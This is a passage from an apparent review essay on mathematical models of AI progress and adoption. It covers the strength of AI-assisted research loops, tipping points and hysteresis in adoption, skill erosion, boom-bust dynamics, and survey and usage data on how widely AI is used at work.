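Ord also shows why a few years of measurements can't establish that an explosion is coming. Suppose that capability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. A forecaster who assumed the equation with C^(x − b) would infer that x exceeds b and predict a singularity, but that prediction comes from the assumed equation as much as from the data. If the monthly rate instead kept rising by 10 points, capability would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which never becomes infinite.

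Whether progress appears to speed up also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a given player. The testing organisation METR measures AI by its time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete with a given reliability. The time horizon could become infinite if a system stopped making mistakes on the tasks in the test, even if it still couldn't learn a new job from a few examples.

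### How strong the research loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to measure P. They multiply three quantities:

P = return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability

To estimate the first quantity, they compare the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so each year developers need about a third as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. They assume that inputs such as staff and chips have grown at the same rate, which makes the return to research 1. They put the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' scores on many tests. For P to reach 1, the remaining quantity must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one more point on the index, the difference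 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the higher-scoring Claude Opus 4.8, has to make research at least 15 percent or so more productive.

The actual gain seems to be lower. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Each point was therefore worth about 9 percent (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which corresponds to a P of 0.56.

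That result is very uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. In the studies that Cunningham and colleagues review, the yearly gain in efficiency ranges from 1.5 times, for methods of training small models, to 10 times, for the whole process of building an AI system. The following table recalculates P for different estimates and for a smaller gain in engineers' productivity, keeping Cunningham and colleagues' other assumptions.

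| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | P if AI makes engineers 4 times as productive | P if AI makes them twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 times | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3 times | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5 times | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10 times | 1.18 | 0.59 |

With the highest estimate of algorithmic progress and the engineers' own estimate of their productivity, AI progress would already be past the threshold. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also covers only the engineers' work, and research needs chips too. By one estimate they cite, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour accounts for a third of research input, making engineers four times as productive multiplies total input by only about 1.6. P would then be 0.19 in their main calculation, and about 0.4 with the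 highest estimate of algorithmic progress.

The effect of each point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last nine points, each of those would have added about 15 percent, enough to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

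By the formula for growth below the threshold, even a P of 0.56 would eventually make algorithmic progress about 2.3 times as fast as with the same growth in purchased inputs and no help from AI. The estimate also leaves out the revenue loop. If that loop contributed another 0.44, the two together would reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated its strength. Consumers appear to value chatbots at far more than they pay for them, so developers collect only part of the value of use. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

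### What developers report

Most of the evidence that AI speeds up research comes from the companies that build AI, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several of their figures. Anthropic reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In Anthropic's comparison, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

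None of these figures measures the speed of discovery. Engineers can merge more code without finding better algorithms, and OpenAI's figure measures how much computing power it devotes to AI coding, not what it gets in return. A share that started near zero can also remain small after a 100-fold increase. The decision test comes closest to measuring research ability, but Anthropic ran it on its own models.

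Evidence from elsewhere suggests smaller gains. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, though these too are people's estimates of their own work. Joel Becker and colleagues found in 2025 that AI made experienced programmers less productive. AI has improved greatly since then, so their result is better evidence of a low starting point than of the present effect. An experiment that gave comparable research teams different models could measure the gain directly. Developers could also publish how much they spend on running AI for research, since Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this.

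### Could the loop run into a bottleneck?

The best argument for a strong research loop is that AI now helps with more of the process, including some of the decisions about what to try. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on a well-defined optimisation problem. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025 gave lower odds on a related question, whether the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among forecasters with strong track records.

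However, models still did poorly on complex debugging, and uneven ability like this can produce a short burst of progress. Suppose that training has two stages, each of which uses half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45 percent. Even if that stage needed no computing power, the total would fall by only 50 percent, so overall efficiency cannot more than double until someone improves the other stage.

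Computing power for experiments is another possible bottleneck. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing power for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. A million AI researchers might have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily extra research labour could make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation spreads across tasks fast enough, so the important unknown is how fast it will spread.

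Some algorithms may also help only when developers have much more computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which algorithms beyond a certain level are useless until the developer can train on a larger scale. The research loop would then depend on the revenue loop, and slow adoption would hold back both. But developers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to build large models. If chips became scarce, they might look for algorithms suited to smaller ones.

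Developers can't increase their spending at the present pace forever without a much larger economy. If their spending started at 1 percent of GDP and tripled every year while GDP stayed the same, it would exceed GDP in a little over four years. Local opposition could slow them sooner. In the United States, it led companies to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

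An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could rapidly improve at designing algorithms, where a computer can check the result, and improve much less at work that is harder to judge. In that case, P could exceed 1 while the economy barely changed. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly spread the progress to other kinds of work.

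## Can adoption stall, reverse or jump to a new level?

In most adoption models, AI use rises until it nears a ceiling. Real adoption could also stay low for years, jump to a higher level, or fall. A model can produce all of these patterns if the advantage of using AI depends on how many people already use it.

### Two stable levels and a threshold

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, describe workers who do a task either with AI or by their own skill, and who tend to copy colleagues who do better. Let F be the fraction of workers who use AI. In a simplified version of their model,

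dF/dt = F(1 − F)(b − s)

Here b is the value of AI-assisted work and s is the value of unaided work, which equals the average worker's skill. An expert's unaided work is worth 1. This is the logistic equation with b − s in place of q, so adoption falls whenever unaided work is worth more than AI-assisted work.

Skill fades without practice. If people who rely on AI eventually lose all of it, average skill settles at 1 − F, and the equation becomes

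dF/dt = F(1 − F)(b − 1 + F)

If b is 0.6, the rate is zero when F is 0, 40 or 100 percent. At 39 percent, unaided work is worth 0.61, slightly more than work with AI, so adoption falls towards zero. At 41 percent, it is worth 0.59, slightly less than work with AI, so adoption rises towards 100 percent. The equilibria at 0 and 100 percent are stable, because adoption returns to them after a small disturbance. The one at 40 percent is an unstable tipping point, where a small disturbance sends adoption towards one of the other two.

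A campaign that raised adoption from 5 to 35 percent would therefore have no lasting effect, but one that raised it to 45 percent and held it there until skills had adjusted would eventually lead everyone to use AI.

### A jump that doesn't reverse

The tipping point falls as AI improves. It is only 10 percent when b is 0.9, but if nobody uses AI, workers still have no AI user to copy. Frigerio and colleagues therefore let a few workers switch at random. They also assume that AI-assisted work becomes less valuable as more people use AI, because the results look alike. The table shows where adoption settles with their parameter values if b slowly rises and then slowly falls.

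| Value of AI-assisted work, b | Adoption while b is rising | Adoption while b is falling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.60 | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| 0.90 | 2.4% | 99.7% |
| 0.95 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

As b rises, the low equilibrium disappears at 0.925. Adoption is then only about 5 percent, but it climbs to almost 100 percent with no further improvement in AI. If b later falls, adoption stays high until b reaches 0.325, so AI-assisted work would have to lose about two-thirds of its value before people gave it up. Adoption therefore depends on its history as well as on the current value of b, which is called hysteresis. When b is 0.6, for example, adoption can be almost zero or almost complete.

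The result holds only if skill loss outweighs the falling value of look-alike work. If long-term AI users kept three-quarters of their skill and the other parameters stayed the same, there would be one equilibrium for each value of b, and past adoption would no longer affect where adoption settles. If the penalty for look-alike work were large enough, adoption could stall partway, with only some people using AI. Occupations would reach their tipping points at different times, so adoption across the economy could look smooth even if it jumped within each occupation.

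### Skills that are hard to regain

People who still work without AI are usually more skilled than average, but the simplified equation doesn't account for this. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models each worker's skill separately, with skill growing through practice and fading with AI use. Lambiotte first leaves out random switching and the penalty for look-alike work, and derives one threshold for adopting AI and another for giving it up.

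A population of experts takes up AI only if b is above 1. Skill loss therefore doesn't make experts adopt any sooner, because they haven't lost any skill yet. The threshold for return is lower. Someone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill, and others will follow only if that person relearns enough before going back to AI. If workers respond only weakly to differences in the value of their work, the population returns when

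b < ρ / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the speed of relearning divided by the rate at which people switch. With a ρ of 0.4 the threshold is 0.29, or 0.32 with the stronger response in Lambiotte's simulations. Doubling the speed of relearning raises it to 0.49. The speed at which skills fade affects neither threshold. Retraining could therefore make dependence on AI reversible, while tools that merely slow the loss of skill would not change the threshold for return.

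The speed of skill loss does affect how long a temporary advantage must last to have a permanent effect. In a version of the model with some random switching, Lambiotte temporarily raised b from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of very low prices might. If workers reconsider their choice about once a week, a 15-week advantage had no lasting effect in any of 20 simulations, but after a 17-week advantage, the population stayed with AI in all 20. When skills faded at a quarter of the speed, the advantage had to last about 37 weeks.

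A slow response can also look like hysteresis. In the same version, both levels of adoption are stable when b is between 0.48 and 0.82. When b rose and then fell, taking about two years each way, adoption rose past 50 percent at b = 1.11 and fell below it at b = 0.19. Most of that difference came from the delay and would disappear if b changed slowly enough.

These results follow mathematically from assumptions that Lambiotte hasn't calibrated against data. The most doubtful assumption is that AI-assisted work is equally good whoever does it. When he let skilled people get better results from AI, the range of b with two stable levels shrank from 0.24 to as little as 0.05. Workers in his model also sometimes copy colleagues who do worse. For example, an expert whose work is worth 1 has a 34 percent chance of copying an AI user whose work is worth 0.6. That assumption matters less, because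 when he let workers copy only those who did better, the range shrank only to 0.20.

The evidence for skill loss is mostly short-term. Frigerio and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which AI improved people's performance in mathematics and reading but could leave them worse at later tasks done without it. They acknowledge that these experiments don't establish a lasting loss.

### A threshold in the ability to adapt

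Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, considers a broader ability, which is to diagnose unfamiliar problems and find new ways of working. People maintain it by exploring, for example by testing several solutions before choosing one. Let z be this ability, from 0 to 1, and e the amount of exploration. With some letters changed, the equations are

dz/dt = ηe z^γ (1 − z) − δ(1 − e)z

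e = 0.85 − 0.6a

where a is the intensity of AI use, η is the speed at which exploration builds ability, and δ is the speed at which ability fades without it. Battu sets η at 4, δ at 1 and γ at 2 to illustrate the model. If a exceeds 0.58, exploration falls below 0.5 and the high equilibrium disappears. Ability then declines towards zero however high it was at the start.

Battu proves that this threshold exists if γ is greater than 1, that is, if people with little ability gain disproportionately little from each hour of exploration. That assumption is plausible, since a team that has lost its mentors and routines may find it hard to rebuild them, but the paper doesn't estimate γ. If γ were 1 and the other values stayed the same, ability would recover from any level above zero once AI use stopped.

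The permanent loss is also harder to reach than the threshold of 0.58 suggests. If people stop using AI, ability recovers unless it has already fallen to about 0.05, compared with a healthy level of 0.95. Falling that far takes about 5/δ, even if people use AI at full intensity throughout. If unexercised ability decayed with a time constant (1/δ) of two years, a society would have about ten years to change course.

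The model also assumes that AI reduces exploration. Battu notes that a system that asks for the user's own diagnosis first, or offers competing hypotheses, could increase exploration and strengthen the high equilibrium. The model has no equation for AI use, and a is set from outside, so the hysteresis is in people's ability, not in adoption. If adoption fell to zero, people could still be unable to adapt.

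### Booms and busts among linked technologies

Roman and Bertolotti obtain reversals from investment instead of skill. They start with their model of linked ceilings, in which a technology, y, and its ceiling, u, follow

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u)

du/dt = σ × (combined lead of related technologies), or zero if they are behind

Growth stalls when y reaches the ceiling u, and resumes if related technologies pull ahead and raise that ceiling. If technologies grow fast and σ is low, they stagnate early at a low level, probably because they close the gaps between them before their ceilings have risen much.

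A second model follows the supply of one product, x, the demand for it, y, and investment, z. With some letters changed,

dx/dt = gz − hx

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

dz/dt = αxy − kz

where g, h, k and r are constants. The term αxy represents sales. They satisfy demand and attract investment, which later adds to supply. Ecologists use the same term for predators that eat prey, with supply here as the predator. When supply outgrows demand, sales fall and investment dries up. Supply then shrinks, demand recovers, and the next boom can begin.

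With Roman and Bertolotti's parameter values, the market dies out if α is below 0.001, because sales attract too little investment to maintain supply. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, it settles at a steady level. Above that, it cycles forever, even without an outside shock.

Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the ceiling u. If the ceiling is ten times as high, cycles begin at an α of about 0.0005. A larger potential market is therefore less stable, which helps explain the results when Roman and Bertolotti combine the two models. They link ten technologies, each to about five others, and let the ceilings rise as before. With α and σ both at 0.001, demand overshoots and then settles. Raising σ to 0.005 produces irregular booms and busts, which generally get bigger because the ceilings never fall.

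These booms and busts are chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start grow until two histories have little in common. In the simulations, a difference of 0.01 in initial demand was enough to cause this. Nobody could forecast the date of a distant crash in such a market, even with the right equations.

In the simulations, demand eventually collapses to zero, and Roman and Bertolotti warn of a new "AI winter", a period when interest and funding dry up, as they did in the 1980s. But the equations don't allow a permanent collapse, because even very low demand grows again once supply has faded. The lasting zero probably comes from the computer, which may round a very small number down to zero. A model with a permanent collapse would need a further assumption, such as a minimum size below which a market disappears.

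Their policy advice is also hard to reconcile with the combined model. They recommend that companies and researchers share knowledge more widely, which would raise σ, but a higher σ pushes the market into boom and bust. They respond that open standards would also make the network less dependent on a few central technologies, and in their simulations such networks stay stable at higher values of σ.

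### A weak test for AI

Roman and Bertolotti compare their models with three sets of data, by eye rather than by statistical fit. The first is computer hardware, where clock speeds levelled off but designers kept improving performance by putting several processors on a chip. This resembles a stalled technology whose ceiling rises. The second is progress in language models, which so far shows only growth. Almost any S-curve could match it, so it is no evidence of a coming bust.

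Only the third set contains the booms and busts that the full model is meant to explain. It consists of 6.1 million transactions from 2017 to 2021 in non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are digital records of ownership traded online. NFT sales rose and crashed irregularly, much like the simulated demand. However, Roman and Bertolotti chose the parameters to illustrate the model's behaviour and didn't calibrate them to any market. Many other models of speculation also produce irregular spikes.

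NFTs are also a poor stand-in for AI. People bought them largely to resell at a higher price, so demand could vanish once buyers stopped expecting prices to rise. A law firm that uses AI to review leases still has a reason to use it after AI companies' share prices fall. A crash in investment would slow the development of new models and might raise the price of using AI, but it could leave most existing use in place. The comparison with NFTs is therefore more relevant to AI's funding than to its adoption.

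### Does weak demand slow adoption?

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, argues that the fall in demand caused by job losses speeds up AI adoption, even though firms with fewer customers might be expected to invest less. As firms replace workers, total wages and spending fall, which squeezes profit margins. Firms then cut costs by replacing still more workers with AI.

Chen's equations don't contain this effect on adoption. With some letters changed, labour's share of income, S, follows

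dS/dt = −d(t) × f − βπ + N

Here d(t) is the fraction of automatable tasks that firms have automated, f is the direct replacement of labour, π is the shortfall in demand, and N is the creation of new tasks for people. The adoption curve d(t) is logistic and depends only on the date. It rises from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling in 2.2 years, regardless of demand. The shortfall lowers labour's share directly, without changing how much firms use AI.

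The mathematics also gives little support for the claim that a spiral could become explosive. With the paper's own parameter values, Chen's formula puts the threshold at an AI capability growth rate of at least 0.44 a year, yet Chen describes a simulation at 0.40 as explosive. In Chen's stability equation, a larger β makes labour's share more stable, although β is supposed to drive the spiral.

Chen presents the model as a stress test, not a forecast. In 2,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters, the median outcome was benign, but about 14 percent of runs produced a demand shortfall of more than 30 percent. Chen acknowledges that falling prices could offset some of the lost wages. Government transfers could also support spending.

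A modeller could add the missing feedback by making the steepness or the ceiling of d depend on π, but it isn't obvious whether that feedback would be positive or negative. A firm with shrinking margins has more reason to cut its wage bill but less money for retraining and reorganisation. In a slump, cheap tools that replace a single task might therefore spread faster, while uses that require rebuilding a whole process might stall.

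### Political backlash

Public opposition can restrain AI more directly, but only after several steps. AI must first cause harm, or fear of harm, that enough people notice. Those people must then press legislators, who must pass a law that regulators can enforce. Each step takes time, and the pressure weakens along the way.

Whether the resulting law slows adoption depends on what it restricts. A limit on training more powerful systems slows the growth of capability, but people can still make more use of existing systems. The diffusion share could even rise if technical reach stopped growing and use caught up with it. A law that requires a doctor to make every diagnosis restricts use itself, and could reverse adoption that has already happened.

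A minimal model shows how fast the response has to be. Let U be AI use and R the strength of restrictions, measured on the same scale:

dU/dt = m(U − R)

dR/dt = n(U − R)

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap between U and R grows at the rate m − n. Suppose U starts at 1, R starts at 0, and m is 0.5 a year. Use levels off at 2 if n is 1, and at 6 if n is 0.6. But if n is 0.4, restrictions never catch up, and use keeps growing for as long as the equations hold. So a modest difference in how quickly politicians respond can determine whether opposition stops the growth of AI use or only slows it.

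Use never falls in this version, because restrictions stop tightening as soon as they catch up. It could fall if legislators responded to harms from several years earlier, because they would keep adding restrictions after growth ended. A single serious accident could also make use fall.

Lobbying could also create a tipping point. Companies that depend on AI have more reason and more money to oppose restrictions, so n may fall as U rises. Opponents might then be able to stop a use of AI while it is rare, but not once a whole industry relies on it.

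### Are the results built into the equations?

The main objection to these models is that their most striking behaviour, the jumps and cycles in adoption, follows from choosing equations already known to produce such behaviour. Battu's threshold depends on a γ above 1, and Roman and Bertolotti's cycles depend on a sales term that ecologists have long used to produce cycles in animal populations.

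Roman and Bertolotti reply that they wanted the simplest model with a clear link between cause and effect, and that it identifies conditions that make a downturn more likely but doesn't predict when one will happen. This is a fair defence of the claim that a market can crash without an outside shock, but it gives no reason to believe that the AI market meets those conditions. Finding out whether it does would require measuring α and σ.

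Lambiotte answers this better, because he changed several of his rules and checked which results held. The model still had two stable levels when he changed how workers copy each other and how fast skills fade, although the thresholds moved. But every version assumes that using AI erodes skill. If people kept most of their skill, or practised enough to maintain it, the difference between the two thresholds would shrink or disappear.

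Modellers can also argue that equations make vague predictions easier to dispute. Battu's model, for example, shows that AI will leave people permanently dependent only if at least two things are true. AI use has to replace the practice that maintains an ability, and people who have lost most of that ability have to find it disproportionately hard to rebuild. Someone could accept the first claim on present evidence and still doubt the second.

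## What do the adoption data show so far?

Estimates of AI adoption that a modeller could use as the starting point for an adoption curve differ widely. In October 2026, 24 percent of American firms with employees were using AI, according to Census Bureau data in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026). In a 2026 McKinsey survey, reported by the news site Asianet Newsable, the figure was 89 percent of organisations. Both figures could be accurate, because the two surveys covered different organisations and used different definitions of AI use.

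Four kinds of data are available, and each comes closest to a different quantity in the models.

| Data | What it counts | Nearest quantity in the models | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey of businesses | Firms that have recently used AI | Adopters | A firm counts in full even if one employee used AI once |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use AI for their job, and the tasks they use it for | Adopters, by occupation and task | People report their own use, and any help from AI counts |
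| Records of ChatGPT and Claude use | Messages, length of output and type of task | Intensity of use | Each covers one company's customers, often without their occupations |
| Spending | Payments for AI products, and investment in AI | The money that funds new capability | Free use leaves no trace, and investment reflects expectations |

Nobody measures the diffusion share directly. That would require counting how often AI could have done a piece of work, as well as how often people used it.

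### The pause of late 2025

The Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services, so a factory that used a chatbot only to draft job adverts could truthfully answer no. Esposito and Zhang, who work for the AI data company micro1, report that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent in October 2025.

That autumn, adoption seemed to stall. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* called demand "surprisingly flimsy" and reported that recent surveys pointed to flat business adoption. Using Census figures released on 20 November, it estimated that adoption weighted by employment had fallen by a percentage point, to 11 percent. The fall was sharp among firms with more than 250 employees.

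The article wrongly described the 11 percent as the share of Americans using AI at work. The Bureau surveys firms, so weighting the answers by employment gives the share of employees whose firm uses AI to produce something. Surveys of workers had already found that about a third used generative AI for their jobs in mid-2024.

In the same month, the Bureau broadened its question to cover AI in any business function, and the reported share of firms using AI jumped to 17 percent. The new wording added about 7 points, which is more than the share had grown in two years under the old wording. Anyone who joins the two series without a correction will mistake the change in wording for a boom in adoption. The change also makes it impossible to know whether the dip would have continued under the old question.

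Adoption kept rising as measured by the new question. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, put it at about 18 percent at the end of 2025. Gowder, summarizing Allen's work, adds that more than 20 percent of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026. By October, adoption had reached 24 percent. If every firm will eventually adopt AI, a logistic curve through the first and last figures has a steepness of 0.51 a year for the old series and 0.47 for the new one. Adoption after the pause was therefore about as fast as the average over the two years before it, and the dip now looks more like noise or a short delay than a ceiling.

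The fall among large firms may also have come more from the wording of the survey question than from a change in AI use. Weighting firms by employment raised the adoption rate from 10 to 11 percent under the old question, but from 18 to 32 percent under the new one in the data that Korinek and colleagues used. Large employers therefore seem to use AI mostly in functions that the old question left out, such as marketing or accounting.

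Surveys of executives give much higher figures. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69 percent of businesses reported using AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The McKinsey survey gives more information about depth of use. It found that 89 percent of organisations used AI in at least one function, but only 46 percent had moved beyond the pilot stage. Outside a small group of high performers, about a quarter had redesigned their workflows around AI, which is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring absorption.

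### Two workers with the same job

The Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of American workers, has included questions about generative AI since August 2024. According to Esposito and Zhang, the share of employed adults using generative AI for their job rose from 33 percent in mid-2024 to 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues use the survey to find out which tasks those people use AI for. Nobody could work through a list of thousands of tasks, so the researchers ask for each respondent's occupation and then show the ten most important tasks for it from O*NET, a government database of what jobs involve. Respondents tick the tasks they regularly do, then the ones for which they have used AI. If 200 respondents prepare financial reports and 80 of them have used AI for this, the adoption rate for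 that task is 40 percent. The researchers asked these questions in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, and the ranking of tasks stayed stable.

Adoption has been described as "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers use it. Use is highest in management, business, finance and computing, and for tasks such as analysing data and writing. It is lowest in personal services and in work that involves handling equipment or dealing with people face to face. Some of that work involves care or safety, where worries about liability may discourage use.

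In the threshold model, firms or people adopt AI once it is worth more to them than it costs. If the benefit depended mainly on the type of work, most people in an occupation would adopt at about the same time. Workers in the same occupation adopt at different times, so a modeller has to allow for differences between individuals, such as their skill with computers, their employer's rules or what their colleagues do.

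Bick and colleagues also compared adoption with "exposure scores", which other researchers devised to predict where AI would have the most direct effect. Depending on the score, these explain between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in adoption across occupations, and between 7 and 44 percent across tasks. Clerical workers use AI less than their scores predict, which Bick and colleagues think may be because they have modest technical skills and face rules on data privacy. Workers with a lot of autonomy use it more than predicted. This fits the AI Futures Project's argument that individuals can adopt AI ahead of institutions, but only for people whose employers let them decide how to work.

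Adoption rates overstate how much work AI does, because a worker who asks AI for help with one report a month counts the same as one who uses it all day. Korinek and colleagues estimated that people used AI for 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. If 45 percent of workers were using it, the average user used it for about 3 percent of their work, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Even if the true share were three times the estimate, the average user would be using AI for only about half a day a week.

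### What the companies' own records add

AI companies can measure how much people use their products without relying on users' memories. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that employers buy and manage for their staff. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors.

The volume of text that the system produced, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, a period that includes the pause in the Census data. Organisations that had joined by June 2025 used about four times as much by the end. If the June total was 1, these existing customers went from 1 to 4 and new ones added another 3, so about half of the growth came from organisations that an adoption survey would already have counted.

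Growth sped up in early 2026 among organisations that had joined at different dates. If this were just each organisation learning to use the product, growth would have sped up at different times. A common cause, such as a better AI model or a new feature, is more likely, and would support models of adoption in which use responds to capability. But the sevenfold figure probably overstates the growth in useful work, because an AI model that writes longer answers produces more tokens even if users ask no more questions.

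Chatterji and colleagues had job titles for some users at 1,764 organisations and looked at who was active six months after each organisation joined. In the average organisation, engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11 percent of weekly users, while executives, founders and partners made up 9 percent. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. The researchers don't know how many people hold each kind of job, so these figures don't show which group is most likely to use AI at all.

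Users also gave ChatGPT many kinds of work. In a given week, more than half used it for documentation or technical writing, and almost half for technical digital work. Many used it for legal questions, market research and financial tasks, but these accounted for relatively few messages.

Among American public companies, adopters had a median of 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the rest. But larger adopters used ChatGPT less per employee. Weighting firms by number of employees, as in the 32 percent figure, therefore gives a better idea of how many people work for an adopter than of how much they use AI.

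Companies were also more likely to adopt if they had previously spent more per employee on sales, administration and management. Chatterji and colleagues treat this spending as a sign of organisational capability, which makes it a rough measure of absorption capacity. Outside technology and research-intensive industries, the estimated effect was half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chatterji and colleagues also counted companies that used only a rival AI product as non-adopters, so some supposed non-adopters may have been heavy users of AI.

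*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that people handed Claude a complete task, with little further discussion, in 39 percent of conversations in August 2025, up from 27 percent about eight months earlier. Among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, 77 percent of use was automation, compared with about half in the ordinary chat product.

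That 77 percent is close to the share of AI use that replaces the worker in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, but the two figures measure different things. A programmer who has Claude write a whole function is automating a task, but she may still have as much work as before. The classification also depends on which AI model does it. When Appel and colleagues reclassified the August conversations with an older model, the share of automation in the chat product fell from 49 to 45 percent.

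The tasks that businesses gave Claude most often tended to be the more expensive ones, so price doesn't seem to be the main thing holding back firms that already use it. Complex tasks depended on giving the model the right background information, which some firms could supply only after costly work on their data. Use also rose strongly with a country's income. Per working-age person, Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the world average, and India used it about a quarter as much as the average.

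Bick and colleagues warn against using such records to work out which jobs AI affects. They compared their survey with records from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. An automatic classifier can detect that a user wants a text edited, but usually can't identify whether the user is a lawyer or a nurse. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are therefore classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4 percent of workers have an occupation that lists this task. The objection applies to Korinek and colleagues' starting value for the affected mass, which they based on records of Claude use.

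### Following the money

It is hard to tell from spending data how much businesses use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites figures from the payments company Ramp showing that fewer than 6 percent of the businesses covered paid for platforms associated with open-source models. But companies can download such models and run them on their own machines, and open models have become much more popular on services that route requests to the cheapest suitable model. A business that relied on free tools would not appear in the data.

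Investment is an even less direct measure of use, because it depends on investors' expectations. Esposito and Zhang cite estimates that US private investment in AI rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025. Higher prices can also account for part of any rise in spending, and Carollo and colleagues find that prices have risen for memory chips and other inputs to data centres.

### AI on the same clock as earlier technologies

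Esposito and Zhang compare AI with earlier technologies by counting years from the first usable product. For computers they start in 1977, when the first mass-market machines went on sale, and for the internet in 1995, when it opened to commerce. For generative AI they start in February 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

| Technology | Share of employed people using it at work |
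|---|---|
| Computers | 25% in year 7, 37% in year 12, 46% in year 16, 56% in year 26 |
| Internet | 16% in year 2, 26% in year 5, 42% in years 6 and 8 |
| Generative AI | 33% in year 5, 45% in year 7 |

Measured this way, AI has spread through workplaces about as fast as the internet and much faster than computers. Starting the count for AI at GPT-2 is questionable, because hardly anyone outside research could have used it in their job. If the count starts instead with the IBM PC in 1981 for computers and ChatGPT in November 2022 for AI, AI reached 45 percent in about three and a half years, while computers took 12 years to reach 46 percent.

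The rate of growth between two surveys doesn't depend on which date is chosen as the start of a technology's spread. Use of AI at work has recently grown by about 6 percentage points a year, compared with a little over 2 points a year for computers between 1984 and 1993. Use of the internet rose by 16 points between 2000 and 2001, then stayed at 42 percent until 2003. Internet use later grew further, so the pause in AI adoption in 2025 may not mean that adoption has reached its limit.

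Outside work, between 39 and 45 percent of adults were using generative AI in years five and six. Home internet access reached that level in year five, home computers in year 22 and electricity in year 26. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, says in *Innovation At The Speed Of AI* (2025) that personal computers took 20 years to become widespread, the internet 12 and smartphones six, and that AI is spreading faster still. But households had to pay for wiring or a computer first, whereas most people can try a chatbot on a device they already own. A person who tried one once may also count as a user.

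Adoption by firms has been slower. Esposito and Zhang compare the 24 percent of firms that use AI with the 25 percent of workers who used a computer seven years after the first PCs. This is a poor comparison because a firm with 500 employees can count as an adopter even if only one of them uses AI. They also note that electric motors supplied about a tenth of factory power eight years after the first long-distance transmission line from Niagara Falls in 1896. That figure measures how much work the technology did, so the closest figure for AI is Korinek and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 percent of work. By this measure, AI is behind where electricity was at the same age, although the electricity figure covers only factories and the AI estimate covers the whole economy.

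### From more activity to more output

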